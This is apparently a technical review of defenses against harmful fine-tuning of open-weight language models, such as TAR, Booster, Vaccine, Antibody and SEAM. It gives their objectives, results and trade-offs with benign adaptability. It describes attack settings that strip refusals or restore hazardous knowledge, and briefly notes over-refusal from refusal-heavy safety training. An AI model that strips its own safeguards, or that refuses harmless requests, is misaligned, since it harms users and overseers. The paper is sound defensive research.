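The paper's formula for the retain loss uses the model with the initial safeguard already applied as the reference model, but its pseudocode uses the original model. If the formula is right, the squared term helps preserve whatever damage Random Mapping has done.

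Tamirisa and colleagues measured the overall trade-off on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack figures below are averages over 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other fields. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps.

| Restricted field | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TAR | Hazardous accuracy, undefended | Hazardous accuracy, TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 35.2% |
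| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 28.6% |

TAR lowers MMLU accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Four unlearning methods in the same comparison lowered it by less than 2.5 points each, but they lacked TAR's resistance, and attacks brought their biosecurity accuracy back above 60%.

The MMLU figures probably understate the loss of capability, because they leave out subjects related to the restricted field. A biosecurity model's score does not include biology, where the loss is likely to be greatest.

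The resistance was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but by 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the attacker's examples. The first release of the paper did not show this because a software bug made the test attacks reuse example orders from training.

The results for refusals are much less favorable. TAR lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 8.1 to 6.3, even after 100 extra steps of ordinary instruction training to restore its abilities. It reduced the success rate of harmful requests after fine-tuning attacks from 72.5% to 63.9%. But it also made the model easier to misuse as downloaded, raising the success rate of harmful requests before any tampering from 14.7% to 31.4%.

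### The price of more resistance

The weight $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ controls how much TAR sacrifices for tamper resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues trained biosecurity versions with two values of this weight, keeping the retain weight fixed at 1.

| Model | MMLU | Hazardous accuracy after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| TAR, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| TAR, $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 4$ | 54.7% | 35.2% |

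A weight of 1 lowers the model's MMLU score by 4.8 points and the attackers' accuracy by 30.6 points, or about 6.4 points of resistance for each point of MMLU lost. Raising the weight to 4 lowers MMLU by another 7.8 points but the attackers' accuracy by only another 4.7, or about 0.6 points of resistance for each point of MMLU lost, roughly a tenth of the earlier ratio.

Since guessing gives 25%, a perfect defense could lower the attackers' accuracy by at most 45.5 points. The lower weight achieves 67% of that reduction, and the higher one achieves 78%. The lower weight looks like the better choice for most developers, although the paper's main results use the higher one.

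An average over many attacks can be misleading, though, because a real attacker needs only one that works. If the higher weight stopped a single attack that had previously recovered all the hazardous knowledge, the average over 26 attacks would fall by less than two points, but the benefit to the developer could be much larger. The right comparison would use the strongest attack at each setting.

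Other experiments suggest that the initial safeguard, Random Mapping, causes much of the drop in general performance. When Tamirisa and colleagues left it out and kept the simulated attacks, the model scored 62.5% on MMLU instead of 54.7%, and the attackers did no better, averaging 35.5%. But the model as released answered 47.3% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with 28.1% for full TAR. The simulated attacks therefore provide nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning, while Random Mapping mainly protects against people who use the model as downloaded.

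A gentler initial safeguard might provide that protection with less loss of general capability. RMU, one of the unlearning methods in the comparison, lowered accuracy on hazardous questions to 31.2% while keeping MMLU at 65.8%. It is unclear whether RMU would combine as well with the simulated attacks.

Damage from the initial safeguard also seems to be partly reversible. MMLU was 59.7% after Random Mapping alone but 62.5% after further training against attacks at a weight of 1, apparently because of the retain loss.

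The two weights give only two points on the trade-off curve, which does not measure adaptability. Tamirisa and colleagues tested benign fine-tuning on the final TAR models, not on the version with the lower weight, so it remains unclear whether a model with a weaker defense would also be easier to fine-tune.

### Teaching a TAR model economics

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether a TAR model can still learn permitted subjects by fine-tuning the biosecurity and chemical versions on economics texts. They then gave the models MMLU's high school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions and checked whether any hazardous knowledge had returned.

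| TAR model | Economics, before | Economics, after | Hazardous accuracy, before | Hazardous accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Chemical security | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The paper concludes that strong tamper resistance can be compatible with benign fine-tuning. The result rules out the worst case, in which the model learns nothing after release, and shows that this particular training run left the safeguard almost intact.

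But the experiment did not include an undefended model trained on the same texts, so we cannot tell whether the five-point gain is normal or a small fraction of the normal gain, or whether the protected model needed more steps to achieve it. Rosati and colleagues' trainability condition requires this comparison.

The improvement may only be a partial recovery of ability the model lost through TAR, which lowered the biosecurity model's overall MMLU score by 12.6 points. If economics fell about as much as other subjects, fine-tuning recovered less than half of the loss and left the model weaker at economics than the original, undefended model. A better test would have used a task that the undefended model could not already do.

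The learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the lowest rate in the simulated attacks. Training at such a low rate is less likely to disturb a safeguard, and it may also keep the model away from the region where the defense interferes with learning. Many users train at higher rates, especially when teaching a model something substantially new. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked TAR with 500 steps of training on ordinary text at 10 and 20 times this rate, but they measured how much hazardous knowledge returned, not how well the model learned the text.

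Economics also has little in common with the study of pathogens and toxic chemicals, so the experiment is weak evidence that biologists and chemists, the users most likely to have trouble, could fine-tune the model for their work.

### Restricted text in a user's data

When TAR stops an attack, the attacked model usually does badly on ordinary questions too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the loss falls on the attacker. But they warn that a benign user whose training data contains some restricted text may suffer the same loss. They advise benign users to make sure their data contains no such text, and acknowledge that this could make the method harder to use.

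The design of the simulated attacks helps explain this risk. One attack trains the model first on ordinary text and then on restricted text. A company that fine-tunes on its own documents, some of them about cell biology, does something quite similar. TAR trains the model to resist this sequence whatever the user's purpose.

Ordinary users could easily miss restricted content in their fine-tuning data, since the developers of TAR at first missed it in their own. After releasing the first version of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that their retain data contained a significant amount of restricted content from Magpie-Align, the kind of instruction dataset that benign users might well choose for fine-tuning.

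For chemistry, users could not check their data against the restricted set because the researchers kept it private. There are good reasons not to publish a collection of texts on chemical weapons, but users would have to guess which of their documents might interfere with training. The paper does not measure how much restricted text it takes to ruin a training run, and this number would matter a great deal to a hospital or a university laboratory.

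### Attacks from a second network

Simulating 64 steps of training in every round takes a lot of compute. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) instead uses a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the attack directly. The hypernetwork takes the protected model's activations on a harmful request as input and outputs a LoRA patch that makes the model more likely to give the harmful answer. The whole process is differentiable, so *AntiDote* does not need TAR's approximation of the gradient.

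Training alternates between the two networks: the hypernetwork learns for a while to generate more damaging patches, then the protected model learns to prefer the safe answer even with the patch in place. To preserve ordinary abilities, AntiDote uses a separate loss, computed without the patch. This loss combines the usual next-token error on instructions and math problems with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions.

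Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on four standard benchmarks and compared them with models that had only ordinary safety training.

| Defense | Average accuracy after fine-tuning | Harmful outputs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 66.2% | 15.2% |
| TAR | 65.3% | 9.7% |
| AntiDote | 66.4% | 6.3% |

In another comparison, AntiDote had higher accuracy after fine-tuning than ordinary safety training on nine of ten models, which ranged from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. For the largest, Gemma-3-27B, accuracy was 95.3% compared with 94.1%, and harmful outputs fell from 44.2% to 9.8%. The abstract reports a utility loss of under 0.5%, but the largest loss among the four benchmarks was 0.6 points, on PrOntoQA, a test of logical reasoning.

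This is better evidence of adaptability than TAR's economics experiment because it includes an undefended model that went through the same fine-tuning. The paper describes the four tasks as benign, but 20% of the training data was harmful, so the accuracy figures show how well the model learned a permitted task during an attack rather than what a benign user would experience. The experiment did not test clean data, which might well give better results.

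The tables also give accuracy only after fine-tuning. A model that answered most questions correctly before fine-tuning could score well without learning much, and final accuracy doesn't show how many steps the model needed to reach it. The small differences between methods could mean that AntiDote preserves adaptability, or that the models had little left to learn on these benchmarks.

Sanyal and colleagues credit the good results to computing the ability loss on the model without the patch. This cannot be the whole explanation, since TAR also computes its retain loss on unattacked weights. Other differences may matter more. AntiDote trains only a small LoRA adapter on the protected model, which limits how far the weights can move. It also protects refusals and does not try to remove knowledge, so it is less likely to disturb what the model knows. For the same reason, it may not preserve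 abilities as well in a model that has to withhold hazardous biology.

### Longer attacks and the cost to adapters

When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened TAR's simulated attacks from 8 steps to 64, the resistance lasted longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes this further with a method called PATCHER. It runs an attack of 300 steps, records the total change in the weights, $\delta$, and reuses it for the next 1,000 updates of the protected model. Each update reduces

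$$\alpha\, L(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the error on safe answers to harmful requests and $\alpha$ is 0.5. TAR treats $\delta$ as constant for a single update, and PATCHER does so for a thousand.

A mathematical argument in the paper supports this shortcut. Suppose that a real attack lasts $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and the simulated one $T_{\text{train}}$, which is no longer. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the relative error in the protected model's gradient is at most about

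$$\eta\,\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big).$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses can curve, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The bound shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. Reusing $\delta$ adds only a term proportional to $\eta^2$, which is much smaller if $\delta$ is not reused for too long.

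The attack in the main experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems. Afterward, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of the harmful requests in one standard test, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training and 91.2% for a retrained version of TAR. It also learned the math about as well as the model with ordinary safety training, reaching 29.6% accuracy on GSM8K. As with AntiDote, this result measures benign learning when a fifth of the training data was harmful.

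Fine-tuning with adapters was less successful. With LoRA, the PATCHER model reached only 16.6% on the math test at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 128 (a higher rank allows a larger set of changes). The paper suggests that a model trained to be insensitive to limited weight changes may not improve enough from the limited changes an adapter can make. Booster, another defense that trains against weight changes, had an even larger drop.

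Some of this gap may come from the learning rate, which was the same for adapters and full fine-tuning even though adapters usually need a higher one. A benign user could raise it, but when the experimenters did so fivefold, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against the PATCHER model rose above 60%.

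## Safety training designed to keep the model adaptable

Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute and can leave a model weaker or harder to train with adapters. Some alignment-stage defenses, which developers apply during safety training before release, need less compute because they simulate one step of an attack or none. These methods train the model to refuse, as ordinary safety training does, and add a condition meant to keep later training from undoing the refusals. None of them is designed to obstruct training in general, so a user's fine-tuning should in principle work as usual.

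Researchers developed most of these methods for fine-tuning services, in which a company such as OpenAI trains its model on data that a customer uploads. The company chooses the learning rate, the optimizer and the number of steps. A developer could also build such a defense into open weights, because it is complete before the customer's data arrives. But in the original papers' tests, the user does not control the training settings.

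### Refusals trained under disturbance

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, traced the loss of refusals to changes in a model's hidden states. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on data with a growing share of harmful examples. The more harmful data they used, the further the model's hidden states on its original safety examples drifted from their starting values. Their method, Vaccine, therefore trains the model to refuse even when something pushes its hidden states off course:

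$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ L_{\text{align}}(\theta,\epsilon).$$

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ is the model's error on refusals to harmful requests, $\epsilon$ is a set of disturbances added to the hidden states at every layer, and $\rho$ limits their total size.

Each update takes two passes through the model. The first computes how the loss depends on the hidden state $e_l$ at each layer $l$ and sets

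$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l} L_{\text{align}}}{\lVert\nabla_{(e_1,\dots,e_L)} L_{\text{align}}\rVert},$$

which to first order is the disturbance that raises the loss the most. The second pass adds these disturbances and updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway. This doubles the time that safety training takes but adds nothing to the user's costs later.

The direction of the disturbance matters for adaptability. When the experimenters used random noise instead of computed disturbances, harmful answers fell only slightly at one noise level, to 53.6%, while the model's accuracy on the user's task dropped to 69.6%. With computed disturbances of strength 2, harmful answers fell to 49.0% and accuracy stayed at 93.6%.

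*T-Vaccine* is a variant of Vaccine that needs less memory. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) points out that Vaccine has to store activations, gradients and disturbances for every layer. T-Vaccine disturbs only the layers where harmful data produces the largest gradients, so developers can run it on a consumer graphics card. The memory saving benefits only the developer, since neither version changes how the user fine-tunes the model.

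### Booster's penalty on harmful progress

Vaccine uses harmful requests in training but no harmful answers. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added harmful answers after comparing two fine-tuning runs on a safety-trained Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning on only harmful examples quickly lowered the model's loss on harmful answers, including answers outside the training data. Fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences that the model labels positive or negative, raised that loss slightly and hardly changed how often the model gave harmful answers.

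Booster tries to slow learning from harmful data without affecting learning from data like SST-2. In the notation used earlier, with $L_H$ for the harmful loss and $g_H$ for its gradient, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_H(\theta) - L_H\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{g_H}{\lVert g_H\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The bracket is the amount by which one simulated harmful step of length $\alpha$ lowers the harmful loss, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalizes it. For a small step,

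$$L_H(\theta) - L_H\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{g_H}{\lVert g_H\rVert}\right) \approx \alpha\,\lVert g_H\rVert,$$

so the penalty mainly shortens the harmful gradient. The released model then sits on a nearly flat part of the harmful loss, where harmful training makes slow progress.

Booster's penalty does not include the benign gradient $g_B$. A plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on benign data lowers the benign loss by about $\eta\lVert g_B\rVert^2$, regardless of the size of the harmful gradient $g_H$. Unlike the defense in the earlier two-weight example, Booster leaves the weights free to move in any direction. It should also reduce accidental damage to refusals, because a benign step changes the harmful loss by about $-\eta\langle g_H, g_B\rangle$, which shrinks along with $g_H$.

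However, the objective does not require the benign gradient to stay large. The same network computes the harmful and benign losses, and flattening the loss on one text probably flattens it on similar texts. A movie review is very different from instructions for a crime, so its gradient may well stay large. The gradient for harmless virology text is less likely to do so if the harmful examples are about dangerous viruses.

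Each Booster update combines three gradients: the gradient of the refusal loss, the harmful gradient at the current weights, and the harmful gradient after the simulated step. Booster saves computation by using the same gradient approximation as TAR. Safety training took 1.86 hours with Booster, compared with 0.54 hours for ordinary safety training.

Huang and colleagues first tried to raise the harmful loss after the simulated step, which is closer to what TAR does, but the loss exploded and the model repeated a single word. Booster avoids this by penalizing the difference between the harmful loss before and after the step, which can be small even when the harmful loss is not high. The harmful loss rose only from 1.58 to 1.74 during Booster training, while ordinary safety training raised it to 3.92. Booster therefore leaves harmful answers more probable than ordinary safety training does,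 and relies on the loss being flat to keep an attacker's fine-tuning from making them likely.

### Noise for harmful text and a longer safety update

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues also developed, tries to leave the attacker with less to recover. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reduce fifteen defenses to a few common objectives, and the one for RepNoise has the form

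$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_H(\theta) + \gamma R(\theta).$$

Here $L_{\text{align}}$ covers ordinary answers as well as refusals, and the minus sign rewards a high loss on harmful text. $R$ measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points that is zero when their distributions match. If the activations carry little information about the text, they provide little useful gradient for harmful fine-tuning.

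RepNoise resembles Random Mapping, the initial safeguard in TAR, and carries a similar risk that the noise will spread to harmless text on related topics.

LoX (low-rank extrapolation) needs no further training. It starts from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, keeps the few directions in which that difference is largest, and moves the weights further along them:

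$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \alpha\,\text{Proj}_k\big(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{before}}\big).$$

$\text{Proj}_k$ keeps the $k$ strongest directions in each weight matrix, and $\alpha$ sets how much further to move the weights. This is meant to move the model into a flatter region, where fine-tuning must change the weights more before the model stops refusing.

LoX requires little computation, but it may affect adaptability. Ponkshe and colleagues found that directions similar to those LoX uses mattered for learning math as well as harmful behavior, so moving a model far along them could disturb abilities unrelated to safety. This evidence is indirect because their experiments filtered later updates and did not change the model's starting weights.

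### Antibody and the hybrid defense

Two 2026 methods build on Booster. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, define the sharpness of the harmful loss as the largest drop available within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_H(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert\le\rho} L_H(\phi).$$

They estimate the minimum with a single harmful step of length $\rho$, which turns this expression into Booster's bracket. What is new is the weight on the penalty. Booster keeps it fixed, while Antibody recalculates it at every step $t$. With the settings in the paper, the formula simplifies to

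$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\ \xi - \frac{\langle\nabla L_{\text{sharp}},\nabla L_{\text{align}}\rangle}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\rVert^2}\right\},$$

where $\xi$ is 5, the same as Booster's fixed weight. If the refusal training is already flattening the harmful loss, the weight falls below 5. If it is making the loss steeper, the weight rises.

Antibody adds another term during safety training. It takes one simulated harmful step and trains the model to give a stock refusal from there.

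Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether this training shortens harmful gradients selectively. After ordinary safety training, harmful examples had longer gradients than benign ones. After Antibody's safety training, the harmful gradients were shorter than before and shorter than the benign ones. This is the most direct evidence that a flatness penalty can affect harmful and benign data differently, at least when the two are as different as in these experiments.

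Antibody's second stage takes place during the user's fine-tuning. For each training example, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the user's answer and to a stock refusal, and it gives little weight to examples where the refusal is relatively likely. As with *Safety Anchor*, this works only if a provider runs the training.

Much of Antibody's protection depends on this second stage. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them GSM8K math problems and 20% harmful, and added the parts of the method one at a time.

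| Method | Harmful answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flatness term only | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Flatness term and reweighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| Full Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% |

An open-weight developer could use the flatness term, which halves harmful answers and raises math accuracy. But Booster did slightly better in the same setting, with 9.1% harmful answers and 16.3% accuracy, so the adaptive weight did not visibly help there. The weight helped more on a news-classification task, where it lowered Booster's harmful answers from 15.9% to 9.0%.

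The refusal term also works without a provider, and Nguyen and colleagues tested it by adding it to Booster. With 1,000 user examples, the term lowered harmful answers from 9.1% to 5.3% and math accuracy from 16.3% to 15.3%, but with 2,500 examples it raised harmful answers from 44.5% to 48.5%. It may therefore help only against small amounts of training.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the hybrid defense, VaccineBooster. VaccineBooster computes the refusal gradient under Vaccine's disturbances, adds Booster's difference of harmful gradients, and applies the sum in one update. Each step takes about four passes through the model.

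Akram and colleagues fine-tuned three protected versions of Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. Before this attack, all three refused every test request. Afterward, the hybrid refused 20%, the Vaccine version 30% and the Booster version 50%, although a content filter rated the hybrid's answers the least harmful. These differences are weak evidence, because the comparison used only ten requests and one run per method, and a second run of the same hybrid refused 40%.

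The Booster component was probably almost inactive as well. Its weight was 0.001, compared with 5 in the original paper, where reducing the weight to 0.1 raised harmful answers from 8.3% to 25.6%. The study also has no model with ordinary safety training for comparison, and it includes no benign task, so it provides no evidence about adaptability.

The *Booster* paper, which tested an earlier combination, did measure accuracy on a user's task. With 500 refusal examples for safety training and 10% harmful data in fine-tuning, adding Vaccine to Booster slightly lowered both the average share of harmful answers, from 45.1% to 41.2%, and SST-2 accuracy, from 94.1% to 93.4%.

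### Accuracy after wholly benign fine-tuning

The *Vaccine*, *Booster* and *Antibody* papers each report one experiment in which the user's data contained no harmful examples. All three trained a LoRA adapter on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples, 20 passes over the data and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Their batch sizes differed, so training took about 4,000 steps for *Vaccine*, 2,000 for *Booster* and 1,250 for *Antibody*.

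| Experiment | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine*, SST-2 | 94.2% | 92.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| *Booster*, SST-2 | 81.5% | 90.8% | 90.3% | 92.9% | not tested |
| *Antibody*, GSM8K | 12.2% | 12.3% | not tested | 16.5% | 15.8% |

The Antibody figure includes the second stage, so it does not show how an open-weight version would learn.

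Most of these results show no loss, and several of the protected models learned the task better than the undefended one. The only loss is the 1.6 points that Vaccine lost in its own paper, equal to eight of the 500 test sentences.

But Vaccine was 1.6 points worse than ordinary safety training in one SST-2 experiment and 9.3 points better in the other. The difference seems to come mainly from the undefended model. In the *Booster* experiment, that model's safety training consisted of 20 passes over 5,000 refusals, with no ordinary questions and answers. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained this way also learns to refuse harmless requests, and that this interferes with the user's task.

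Their other results support this explanation. When they replaced 50 of the 1,000 movie reviews with harmful examples, the undefended model's accuracy rose from 81.5% to 91.7%. With 100 harmful examples it reached 93.1%, almost the same as Booster's 93.2%. Harmful examples contain no information about movie reviews, but training on them can make a model less likely to refuse. Booster's 11-point advantage on benign data may therefore disappear in a comparison with a commercial model, whose safety training usually includes many ordinary conversations.

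Over-refusal explains less of Booster's advantage on GSM8K, where adding harmful data lowered the undefended model's accuracy, from 12.2% to 10.9% when 20% of the examples were harmful. Booster's lead of about four points on 1,000 test problems, averaged over three runs, is also too large to be chance. Booster may disturb the model's normal way of answering less than long training on refusals does, which would fit Booster's much smaller rise in harmful loss.

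SST-2 is also a very easy test of learning. Before any fine-tuning, the Vaccine model labeled 17.6% of the sentences correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. It was evidently not answering in the required format, so much of what it learned from fine-tuning may have been how to reply with a single word.

### Accuracy when some of the data is harmful

Most published accuracy figures come from fine-tuning on data mixed with harmful examples to simulate an attack. These figures show whether a user can still get a useful model from contaminated data, which matters to a fine-tuning service. They are an imperfect guide to benign fine-tuning because the harmful examples can improve accuracy, as the SST-2 results show.

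Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 900 GSM8K problems and 100 harmful examples, again for about 2,000 steps. The table shows math accuracy after this fine-tuning, and its last row shows the average share of harmful answers.

| Model | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | RepNoise | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.1% | 13.6% | 13.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66.8% | 63.6% | 63.7% | 70.0% |
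| Gemma-2-9B | 59.5% | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.4% |
| Harmful answers, average | 29.2% | 12.9% | 25.1% | 5.6% |

On math, a harder task than SST-2, Vaccine and RepNoise lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points in all three models. RepNoise also gave little protection. Models trained with Booster gave the fewest harmful answers, and two of the three were more accurate than with ordinary safety training.

For Gemma, the paper also reports math accuracy before fine-tuning, so lost ability can be separated from lost adaptability. The model scored 13.8% after ordinary safety training, 12.8% after RepNoise, 9.5% after Vaccine and 13.4% after Booster. Fine-tuning then added 45.7, 44.3, 43.0 and 45.0 points respectively. The Vaccine model ended up 7 points below the model with ordinary safety training, but 4.3 points of that gap existed before fine-tuning, and only 2.7 came from learning less. A gain of about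 45 points from 900 problems suggests that fine-tuning mostly brought back math ability that the models already had.

Vaccine's own experiments on Llama-2-7B also showed a loss in math accuracy. With harmful examples in the data, the protected model scored 22.4% on GSM8K in one comparison and 20.2% in another, while a model with ordinary safety training scored 23.4% and 23.2%. A model without any safety training scored 27.8%, so ordinary safety training lowered accuracy more than Vaccine's added protection did.

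The *Vaccine* paper also measured part of a trade-off curve by varying the strength of the disturbances, $\rho$, with SST-2 as the user's task. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 2 lowered the share of harmful answers from 54.4% to 49.0% and accuracy from 94.4% to 93.6%. Raising it further to 10 lowered harmful answers to 44.2% and accuracy to 89.0%. The first increase reduced harmful answers by almost seven percentage points for each point of accuracy lost, and the second by only about one. TAR showed a similar pattern.

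Even with the best of these settings, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 43.8% of the test requests before anyone had fine-tuned it. This experiment therefore shows little about whether Vaccine can preserve both strong refusals and adaptability.

The same kind of test showed no trade-off for Booster. As Huang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100, the share of harmful answers fell from 25.6% to about 5% and then rose to 77.2%, while SST-2 accuracy stayed between about 93% and 94%. SST-2 is probably too easy to show how much resistance impairs benign fine-tuning, since accuracy was nearly the same whether the model resisted well or failed to resist.

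The protection was much weaker in open-ended training, which is closer to how many people adapt a chat model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 700 examples, 90% of them instructions with high-quality answers from GPT-4 and 10% harmful. The Booster model gave harmful answers 36.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% after ordinary safety training. The two models' answers were about equally good, scoring 45.2% and 45.7% respectively. This run made 100 passes over the data instead of 20, which may partly explain the weaker protection. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of the test, with 20% harmful data, even full Antibody gave harmful answers 24.2% of the time. Its answers won 58.1% of comparisons against a reference model, compared with 61.4% for ordinary safety training.

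### When the user controls the training

The fine-tuning runs in these papers are mild compared with open-weight attacks. Most use 1,000 examples, no more than a quarter of them harmful, and a low learning rate. Booster's protection weakens even within this range. On GSM8K mixtures with 10% harmful data, the model's share of harmful answers rose from 3.6% with 500 examples to 38.5% with 2,000. Nguyen and colleagues found that it also rose quickly with a higher learning rate or more passes over the data. Someone who has the weights can change all of these settings. When Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer on harmful data, the protection from both Vaccine and Booster weakened on every model they tried.

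Booster's mechanism gives another reason to expect this. All these papers fine-tune with AdamW, a common optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. When a batch contains mostly benign examples with large gradients, the small harmful gradients have little influence on the update. When all the data is harmful, no larger gradients outweigh the small ones, and AdamW scales them up. A flat harmful loss should therefore protect better against lightly contaminated data, the main worry for a fine-tuning service, than against an attacker who trains only on harmful examples.

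Teaching a model a new language or a large body of technical text would probably require far more data and a higher learning rate than these experiments used. The results do not show that a protected model would learn normally under those conditions, or that its refusals would last. They also come only from LoRA training, and Booster performed poorly with adapters in the PATCHER experiments, which suggests that its good results here may not carry over to other models and settings.

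An open-weight developer has to choose one version of the defense for every later use, whereas a fine-tuning service can adjust its training settings when a customer's task goes badly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best values of Booster's $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ differ between tasks, and that a single choice may not suit all of them.

The largest gap in the evidence is the choice of benign tasks. Movie reviews, news categories and grade-school math have almost nothing in common with the harmful examples, which come from a dataset of questions about subjects such as crime, abuse and discrimination. A flatness penalty or noisy activations would be most likely to interfere with harmless tasks on related subjects, such as moderating abusive posts or answering questions about criminal law. A more informative experiment would fine-tune the protected and undefended models on tasks like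 these, with no harmful examples in the data, and compare their accuracy throughout training.

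## Defenses that make harmful training ruin the model

An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model needs the result to be both harmful and capable. Most of the defenses described so far try to stop the model from becoming harmful. Self-destruction defenses let harmful training proceed but make it reduce the model's general capability, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. Zloczower and colleagues classify three of fifteen defenses this way: SEAM, CTRAP and SDD.

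This approach could suit benign users well because it does not need to slow their training. But if a benign user's data triggers the self-destruction by mistake, the user's model may stop working, whereas a similar mistake by a defense that flattens the loss only makes the model learn slowly.

### SEAM's opposed gradients

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built SEAM to set a model's harmful and benign gradients in opposing directions before its release. To do so, SEAM minimizes the cosine of the angle between them:

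$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{\langle g_H, g_B\rangle}{\lVert g_H\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}.$$

The closer this value gets to −1, the more directly a harmful step undoes what the model has learned from benign data.

Minimizing the cosine requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights move. That information is in the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. SEAM avoids computing it because it only needs the Hessian's effect along one direction for each loss. For the harmful loss, that direction is

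$$d_H = \bar g_B - c\,\bar g_H,$$

where $\bar g_H$ and $\bar g_B$ are the gradients scaled to length 1 and $c$ is their cosine. This is the part of the benign direction at right angles to the harmful one. SEAM moves the weights slightly along it, computes the harmful gradient again and takes the difference:

$$H_H d_H \approx \frac{g_H(\theta + \epsilon d_H) - g_H(\theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

It does the same for the benign loss with the roles reversed. The main part of the error is proportional to $\epsilon$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ reduces the error until numerical rounding error dominates. Wang and colleagues used 0.001. Values of 0.000001, or of 0.01 and above, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the collapse.

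SEAM adds two more terms. The first, an unlearning term, raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps to learn them and damages the model more in the process. SEAM takes the logarithm of this term to keep it from ruining the model before release. The second term trains the model on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful prompts. Only this term directly preserves the model's abilities, because SEAM has no ordinary retain loss on benign answers. Wang and colleagues found that the refusals preserved capability better than such a loss, and that capability fell almost to chance without them.

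They then attacked Llama-2-7B with 250 steps of full fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. In the table, capability is the average score on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, and harmfulness is the average score from a trained classifier.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Capability, undefended | Capability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
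| $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |

At the highest of these rates, the SEAM model did about as well as guessing, and its answers were strings of short words and punctuation. Without the opposed-gradient term, attacks left capability almost unchanged, so that term causes the collapse.

### What SEAM costs a benign user

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the SEAM and undefended versions of Llama-2-7B on the same permitted tasks. The last three rows show results from training on groups of MMLU subjects.

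| Test | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| General capability at release | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| SST-2 after fine-tuning | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| AG News (news categories) after fine-tuning | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K after fine-tuning | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| AlpacaEval (instruction following) after fine-tuning | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| Math and logic after fine-tuning | 44.7% | 43.3% |
| Medicine after fine-tuning | 51.2% | 51.8% |
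| Law and politics after fine-tuning | 52.8% | 53.5% |

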